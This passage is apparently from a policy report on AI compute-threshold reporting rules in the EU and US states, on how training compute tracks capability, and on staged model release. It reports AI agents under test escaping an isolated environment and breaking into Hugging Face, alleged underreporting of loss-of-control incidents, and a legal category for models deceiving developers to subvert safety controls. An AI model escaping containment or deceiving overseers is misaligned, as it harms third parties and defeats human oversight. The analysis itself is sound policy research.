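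The Commission's page on these duties gives an address for notifications and guidance on how to make them, but not the number received. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. Outsiders could estimate compliance by comparing a complete list with independent counts, such as the roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 that Kumar and Manning cite. However, these counts are also estimates, since many developers do not disclose their training compute, and a model missing from the list might have won an exemption.

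The duties became enforceable a year after they took effect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that enforcement would begin that August. The Act now lets the Commission demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

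The firms that sent notices in the first year faced no fine for staying silent. Their notices suggest that they were willing to report, or wanted to start well with a regulator that would soon have powers. Comparing that year with the months since August 2026 would not show whether penalties matter, because larger training runs would have increased notifications anyway. Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

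The 10^25 FLOP threshold may change. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it, and that as of April the Commission had not committed to doing so. Evidence on compute and capability is needed to judge whether the threshold still picks out the right models. Raising it would reduce the number of notices even if no developer changed its conduct, so records from before and after the change would be hard to compare.

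### Three state laws with the same trigger

After the federal government dropped its compute threshold, American states adopted the same number. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California and Illinois place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

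The states differ mainly in timing and in how much they rely on the developer's own account. The dates and deadlines below come from CSIS, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028; a ban on false statements starts in January 2027 |
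| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Developer writes and publishes one | Developer writes and publishes one | Developer writes and publishes one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit | Optional; developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators | Optional; same disclosure | Every year |

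The audit row does not show requirements that were dropped from earlier drafts. According to CSIS, an early version of the New York bill required outside evaluation, but fierce opposition led to its removal. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS finds that, among the bills it examined, the strictest proposals failed and the modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law.

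Compliance is weaker evidence that a law changed behavior if developers were already doing what the law requires. If a developer published a safety framework voluntarily in 2024 and another in 2026 because the law required it, the state would record full compliance even though nothing had changed. California's Office of Emergency Services acknowledges in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though it adds that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

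Developers can also comply by giving a thin explanation. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. On this view, the laws stop a developer from quietly abandoning a precaution when a competitor gets ahead. The effect may be real, but the record doesn't show whether a firm kept a safeguard because of the law or would have kept it anyway.

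### California's first year

The main duties in California's law are in force, but those in New York's and Illinois's are not, so those two states have no incident reports to count yet. In California, developers send incident reports through a confidential portal at the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The portal's page gives no number of submissions. According to McGuireWoods, the office must provide anonymised totals of safety incidents every year from 2027.

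Those totals may be lower than readers expect, because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds:

- theft of a model's parameters, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means something like more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
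- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The National Law Review adds a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer in order to subvert safety controls.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets. Most people would consider this a serious breach, but it involved no reported injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue about whether the deception clause applies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want to lower the law's threshold so that it covers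 more incidents like this one.

An official summary could therefore be accurate in showing no critical incidents in 2026 even if AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that year. A foreign government that treated the zero as a safety outcome would already be wrong about California before using the figure to predict anything about its own country.

The best public figures on what developers know come from outside the reporting system. In October, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and on 16 November he sued the company. As International Business Times UK describes the complaint, OpenAI had voluntarily reported 27 incidents to the public in which it lost control of its agents, but when compelled to answer, it told investigators of more than 80, about three times as many.

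No court has tested these allegations, and not all 80 incidents were successful attacks. Companies may also take time to investigate an incident before they publish it. The gap also does not show how much OpenAI filed under SB 53, since those reports are confidential and many of the incidents may not have qualified. It does suggest that voluntary public counts are a poor substitute for requiring companies to answer specific questions.

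The investigators also had a reason to ask, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. ARI, an American advocacy group, complained mainly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well, although the resulting case does not enforce SB 53, as far as press accounts show. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) names two claims, one under the state's general unfair competition law and one for public nuisance.

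An OpenAI spokesperson disputes this account in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), saying that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also points to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published.

The remedies help explain why general law might appeal to a prosecutor. Besides civil penalties, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties themselves are smaller than under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. The unfair competition claim allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for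 such a company.

Officials have also changed their own conduct. In September, after the hackings became public, Governor Newsom told state agencies to propose stronger rules. The November proposals, described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would widen the range of reportable incidents, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. Legislators have not yet acted on them. CalMatters traces the proposals to the publicised hackings and does not credit filings under SB 53. So California officials did respond to information, but the reporting duty does not seem to have supplied it.

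### What one record can tell another regime

A prediction from California to New York is about as safe as any in this field if it concerns only whether firms will file, because the same few companies will have to write nearly the same documents. Mondaq reports that OpenAI has already published a single governance framework designed to match all three state laws. The laws also apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a firm cannot avoid them by basing itself elsewhere.

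This convergence makes the records less informative collectively. If OpenAI sends one framework to three states, the three filings provide only one piece of evidence about how OpenAI behaves. The overlap may grow. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. The research organisation LawAI describes a draft federal bill, the GAAIA, with transparency and incident duties similar to those of California and New York. A federal regulator under that bill could see high compliance because firms had already done the work, so it should be cautious about attributing that compliance to the federal law.

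The states could learn from each other where their rules still differ. From January 2027, some incidents may be reportable within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Officials could compare the two reports to see what the firm learned in the extra days. This opportunity may not last, because a lawyer who has to meet New York's deadline has little reason to wait before filing in California. There may also be no incidents to compare if definitions are as narrow as California's.

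Illinois's audits are new, and the other two states provide little evidence about them. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. California's advisers have suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. Illinois will have reports from every large developer by the end of 2028, but it will not know how far to rely on them if that pressure affects the audits.

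Experience with the federal order, the states or Europe is a weaker basis for predicting results in the others, partly because their legal authority differs. The Defense Production Act allowed the White House to go from an order to a compulsory survey in three months, but relying on it also let the next president cancel the reporting duty. A country without a comparable emergency or defence statute would need to legislate first, so it would start later, but its rule might last longer. American officials could also question firms that were mostly in the United States. California has the same advantage because several of the largest developers are based there, while Illinois and most foreign governments can bargain only with access to their markets.

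Penalties and workload differ even more. The American proposal would have taken each of 15 rich companies perhaps 333 hours a year, with a promise to keep their answers secret. The EU requires risk assessments, mitigation and incident reports, backed by fines of up to $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A firm that filled in the Commerce survey without complaint may still argue with the EU over whether its model is exempt. The lower European threshold also applies to smaller developers that never had to answer the American survey, so the American record doesn't cover their behaviour.

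Confidentiality makes it hard to apply findings about candour elsewhere. A developer may describe a failed safety test frankly to an agency that is legally barred from publishing the account, but more vaguely in a framework that journalists and competitors will read. California collects both kinds of document, so its officials could check whether the public version leaves things out. Other governments would need California to share what it found. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) hope that California's experience will supply evidence for federal policy, but that depends on someone having access to the evidence.

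Staffing may matter more than any of this, but the public documents reveal the least about it. The American proposal gives the hours that firms would spend writing answers but not the hours that officials would spend reading them. The federal bill that LawAI describes would give the agency in charge $100 million a year, which indicates what its drafters think the work requires, although the agency would also oversee auditors. California's filings go to an emergency management office, which one of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined. An agency without engineers to spare may file an evasive answer as complete instead of asking a second question, and a count of reports received would not distinguish it from an agency that did ask.

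## How well training compute keeps tracking capability

Every compute reporting rule so far assumes that officials should hear about the models with the most training compute. If that assumption fails, a country could copy such a rule, staff the agency well and receive complete reports, but still learn little because the models that concern officials never trigger a filing.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold stays effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold aren't dangerous. A developer could get around the monitoring by spreading one run across many small clusters. The run would still exceed the threshold, but officials would struggle to detect it if the developer didn't report it. Possible remedies include limiting the memory of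 unmonitored clusters and having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise these transfers.

Most of the evidence concerns the condition that models below the threshold stay harmless, which depends on how closely capability follows training compute.

### The 2024 debate

Heim and Koessler based their case for using training compute as a proxy for capability on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have measured between training compute and a model's prediction error. They also thought compute was hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less useful, but with a given set of methods it cannot cut training compute without getting a weaker model. They acknowledged that larger models did worse on some tasks, at least for a while, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly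 while prediction error falls smoothly.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on selected data, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training when they wrote, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they expected regulators to detect those gains by testing the finished model. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act instead suggests counting all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release.

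The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to the summary in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore capability that comes from how people use a model. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what thresholds are for. Both sides accepted that compute is a crude proxy, but they disagreed about whether it is good enough to select models for a closer look and how soon it would stop working.

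Heim and Koessler did not expect training compute to stop tracking capability abruptly. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* used pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Pre-training compute still matters, but less relative to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and inference compute, the computing a model does while it answers. Hooker's worry about the speed of change has held up better than Heim and Koessler's expectation. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training has held up worst, because it relied on the later stages using little compute.

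### How many models will cross the thresholds

Even if compute tracked capability perfectly, a fixed threshold would catch more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many by estimating the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models:

1. They assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This blends a detailed estimate of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3, giving the lower figure three times the weight.
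2. Developers spend 40% of that compute on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. The largest run each year takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. Developers divide training compute between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
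5. A computer draws models at random from each size range until that range's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

Suppose developers spend 10^27 FLOP on released models in one year, and the largest run takes a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. Models that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run account for 90% of the total, or 9 × 10^26. If they average 8 × 10^25, there are about 11 of them, and all exceed the EU threshold.

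The medians for the total number of models released by the end of each year are:

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |

The median forecast is also that three models will exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. When the EU agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the largest known training run was only five times bigger. Five years later, a model that just crosses the threshold might be trained with a thousandth of the compute used for the largest ones, so a notice would give the Commission much less information about where the most capable models are.

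Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This is a fairly easy test, since they had fitted the method to data that included those years. For the end of 2024, they estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with 24 on record, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

For later years, the best public check is a list kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI training runs. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch AI thinks are probably below but cannot rule out. The list runs to mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's forecast for that point is about halfway between 23 and 45, so 33 is close to what they expected. Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning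 forecast three to 11 by the end of that year.

The list can't be used to test the forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026, because in November 2026 it still had no model newer than mid-2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate forecast based on how much money developers will invest in the largest training run, how much computing a dollar buys and how long a run lasts. It predicts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in an optimistic one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

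Both forecasts count models, and the number of filings could be higher or lower. It could be higher because Epoch AI counts a model and its further-trained versions as one, while a law might require separate reports from companies that modify a model. It could be lower because, as Kumar and Manning point out, neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in China. An agency can infer from these forecasts that its work will probably multiply, but it shouldn't base its hiring on the medians.

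### What outsiders can still measure

Epoch AI labels each compute estimate on its list by reliability. Nine of the 33 are "high-precision", 14 are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative". No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is in the high-precision group. Most of the high-precision estimates are for models whose developers published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which are enough to calculate compute.

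Where those numbers are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that would match another model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator using it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

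Estimates made this way also can't show whether compute still tracks capability, because the method assumes that it does. Epoch AI did not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer. These models' scores reflect both training and inference compute, which an outsider cannot separate. Ansari's review of documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shows that all three sold such models by 2026. Outsiders can still guess from the hardware a developer owns that its new flagship model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but they can rarely say with confidence whether the total was above 10^26.

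Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. It estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both judgements are right, GPT-5 was under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and ranking the two models by training compute would have put the weaker one first.

One pair of models from one company doesn't show that training compute has stopped tracking capability in general. The mismatch may also be temporary. A developer that gets more out of reinforcement learning than out of a bigger pre-training run will shift its spending, and total compute can dip during the shift, then rise again as reinforcement learning grows. But a reporting rule applies to each model as it arrives, and here the stronger successor may be further from triggering it than the earlier model was.

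Regulators should be better placed than outsiders to know how much compute a developer used, because they can demand its records. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to verify them.

### Routes below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a model's capability can rise while its recorded training compute stays below a threshold. The last column of the table applies the paper's estimated savings to a model that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP.

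| Route | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute | Training compute then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains an existing model further | No general figure | Depends on whether the law counts the extra training |
| Reuse of existing models | A new model learns from an older one, for instance by imitating its outputs (distillation) | Up to about tenfold | About 10^25 FLOP |
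| Model expansion | The developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% | 2.4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| More compute at the time of use | The model reasons for longer or makes many attempts | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | About 10^24 FLOP |

These figures are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that they come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. They found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% in a model's performance once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore suggest counting fine-tuning towards the threshold when it exceeds 15% of that compute.

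On these estimates, the EU's lower threshold would still cover a model made by expansion that fell below the American threshold. It might cover a reused model, but it would not cover a model that relied heavily on inference compute. So a country with a threshold of 10^26 cannot assume that its threshold will cover every model that the EU's covers, and the difference will grow as developers use these methods more.

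Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four. Distillation produces a cheaper model and fine-tuning a more useful one, whether or not a threshold exists. A reporting rule could therefore miss a growing number of capable models without anybody trying to evade it, and a regulator that looked only for deliberate evasion would not anticipate the problem.

Pistillo and Villalobos would fix the rules by adjusting the compute figure. For example, if a developer reused an older model, regulators would allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold when deciding whether the new model crosses the threshold. To do this, they would need to know which models the new one was built from, which is harder to establish than the size of a single training run, especially if the developer downloaded an older open-weight model.

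Inference compute is the hardest of the four to fit into a threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that someone could use more inference compute to make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because its performance would reach a plateau that takes substantial research to overcome. A company serving millions of people also cannot spend 1,000 times more on every answer, though a user who needs a single good answer to a hard problem might pay for it.

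If the threshold included inference, whether a model crossed it would depend on how people used the model. A developer can tell a regulator how much compute a training run took, but not how much inference compute each customer will use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that adding a second, smaller training threshold alongside 10^26 might save the approach, but still describes inference as a big challenge.

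### Controls at the time of use

If capability increasingly depends on use, regulators could tie some duties to use. Ansari (September 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for this: six for monitoring what a model is doing, seven for verifying that the monitoring data are true, and seven for intervening. The list relies on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. Providers count the tokens (pieces of text) each request uses because they bill by the token. They also know which account sent each request, and they can filter a model's outputs, limit the number of requests and cut off a customer. The other five include measurements of the energy each request consumes and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given answer.

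The fact that a technology is in production does not mean regulators can rely on it as a control. Ansari tests each mechanism against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the company deploying the model, the user, and anyone who modifies the model) at three levels of skill. Of these twelve combinations, output filtering is adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. None of these mechanisms is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the surrounding platform may remain in place.

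The fifteen mechanisms are therefore ready only where the deployer cooperates and users have low or medium skill. If a company wanted to hide how much inference compute it was giving a dangerous task, the regulator would be relying on the company's own measurements. Self-reported training compute has the same weakness. The mechanisms also lose most of their effect when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no bill or account.

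The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious about the other two, both of which Ansari counts among the fifteen.

Reporting on use also raises more privacy concerns than reporting on training, because request logs show what a company's customers asked. A legislature that finds firms willing to disclose their training runs therefore learns little about whether those firms or their customers would accept a duty to disclose use.

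### The reply that a threshold is only a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, since Heim and Koessler proposed them only as a first filter and expected regulators to update the number and add other criteria over time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a mistake does little harm when the duty is only to register a model, because some companies will just do more paperwork than regulators intended. It accepts that the benefits and drawbacks of rules restricting what developers may release need to be weighed carefully.

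The paperwork argument is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't cover dangerous models below it. When the threshold misses a dangerous model, the government gets no warning, and all the routes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe lead to misses of this kind.

Updating the compute threshold helps only if regulators know whether to raise or lower it, and Heim and Koessler gave reasons for both. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because developers can then reach a given capability with less compute. Regulators would have reason to raise it if the models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if it starts to burden many small developers.

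In Europe, most of the political pressure is to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA called the threshold outdated and complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise it. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028, from 165 to 81. By Epoch AI's estimates, the higher threshold would also have excluded GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

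The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself, through a delegated act. It is less clear whether it will also rely less on the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Defenders of the compute proxy rely on those criteria to identify risks that compute doesn't indicate.

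A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, with officials resetting the cut-off every three months, say. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number an agency could plan for. But a model as dangerous as last year's best would fall below the cut-off once somebody trained a much larger one, even if nothing had made it safer. The rule therefore suits risks that come from a model being ahead of all others much better than risks that come from what a model can do.

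Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests or the number of users. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a model trained on specialised data might have dangerous abilities in one area and still score poorly on general tests. Officials also can't test a model until it exists or count its users until it is released.

### Which lessons survive a change of proxy

Suppose a country replaces its compute threshold with a requirement that every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue report on its most capable model. Some of what officials learned under the old rule should still apply, as long as the questions and the kinds of firm stay similar: how many hours a firm needs to describe its safety tests, how much engineering skill officials need to understand the answers, and whether a promise of secrecy makes firms more candid. These depend on the questions,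 whichever rule triggers them.

Lessons about early warning transfer less well. A compute rule can give officials notice months before a model exists. A revenue rule can do this too if it requires companies to report planned training runs, but a rule triggered by test results or user numbers can't. Officials who switched to such a rule would lose the lead time they had used to prepare defences. They would also lose an outside check, because a cloud company's records can confirm how much computing a customer did but not how capable the resulting model is.

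The lesson that transfers least well is what officials can infer when a developer reports nothing. In 2023 an agency could reasonably assume that such a developer had no model near the frontier. Distillation and inference compute weaken that assumption even if the law doesn't change. Reweighting old results to match the new mix of models would not fix the problem, because the catch rates change too. An agency that keeps its compute threshold therefore needs new evidence about what the threshold misses. Each year it could test a sample of models from below the threshold and count how many perform as well as those above it.

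## Staged release from GPT-2 to the restricted cyber models of 2026

Staged release offers no comparison like the one available for a compute threshold, where an agency can test models from below the threshold and compare them with the models above it. Most of what the public knows about staged release comes from the developers' own accounts.

A case report of this kind can establish that something is possible. If outsiders get into even one restricted model, that shows access limits can fail, and no comparison group is needed. The order of events can also rule out an explanation, since a delay cannot have kept a capability from people who already had it. But a single case cannot show how much harm an immediate full release would have done. Case reports are more informative when something goes wrong than when nothing happens, because a year without incidents can have many causes.

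### GPT-2 and its quiet nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, nine months after the announcement. In May, it also published sample texts from all four versions so that researchers could build detectors for machine-written text before the larger models were available.

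Four research partners worked with GPT-2 under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's writing after further training on a particular subject. Agreeing terms with the partners took extensive negotiation.

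OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and gave this as one reason for releasing the two largest versions.

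The order of events counts against the explanation that staged release kept misuse low by withholding the strongest model from people who would have misused it until others had prepared. Before OpenAI released the full model, students at Brown University had built and published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also replicated GPT-2, but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated actors could replicate the results even if OpenAI released nothing more. If misuse stayed low once the Brown model was public, OpenAI's delay was probably not the reason.

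GPT-2 may also have been too weak to do much harm. Producing convincing messages reliably, without a person checking them, was still difficult. People on the forums talked about spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but OpenAI saw no progress beyond talk. Cornell researchers found that increasing the model's size made its text harder for people to detect, but with diminishing returns. If the largest version was only slightly more deceptive than the one before, OpenAI kept little extra capability from the public by holding it back.

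People may also have misused GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing. Monitoring forums can expose amateurs, but states and organised criminals rarely plan in public, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model. If monitoring caught one disinformation campaign in five (an invented rate) and there were three campaigns, the chance of missing them all would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

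GPT-2's weakness seems the best explanation for why amateurs failed to misuse it, because OpenAI could see what they were attempting and why it didn't work. For states, the record doesn't show whether the model was harmless or they used it in secret. If staging prevented misuse in 2019, developers have a reason to copy it today. But if GPT-2 was harmless anyway, its release never tested whether staging prevents harm, and the nine months without known misuse provide no evidence about a model that can break into computers.

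The release provides better evidence about process outcomes. OpenAI learned from the early stages that the threat from less skilled actors was less immediate than it had thought. Around the same time, researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington also released their text generator GROVER in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. These developers may have followed OpenAI's example or decided independently to be cautious.

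### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The restricted models of 2026 can find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Flaws and exploits are much easier to count than persuasion. When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both tasks. It kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. Eight weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many of these organisations supply power, water, healthcare or communications.

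Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Earlier in the year, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 from two weeks of work with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not say how much time Mozilla spent with the newer model, so some of the twelvefold increase may reflect longer or more intensive searching.

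Mozilla's figure is unusual because it covers fixes. Anthropic published no total for the flaws its partners fixed, and it withheld details of unfixed flaws to avoid helping attackers.

More information is available on open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

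Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, so it expected many more patches soon. It had probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first reason no longer holds. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects. All of those had passed the 90-day mark by late August. As of 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 disclosed flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws. Even if all 629 had been disclosed by May, fewer than 40 percent of the early reports would have led to a recorded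 repair. The dashboard also includes flaws found by other Claude models, so it does not isolate the effect of the restricted one.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. The security company VulnCheck has tracked the ledger since its launch, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger's figures from early September and early November. The last row of the table gives the totals from Anthropic's dashboard.

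| Open-source findings | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

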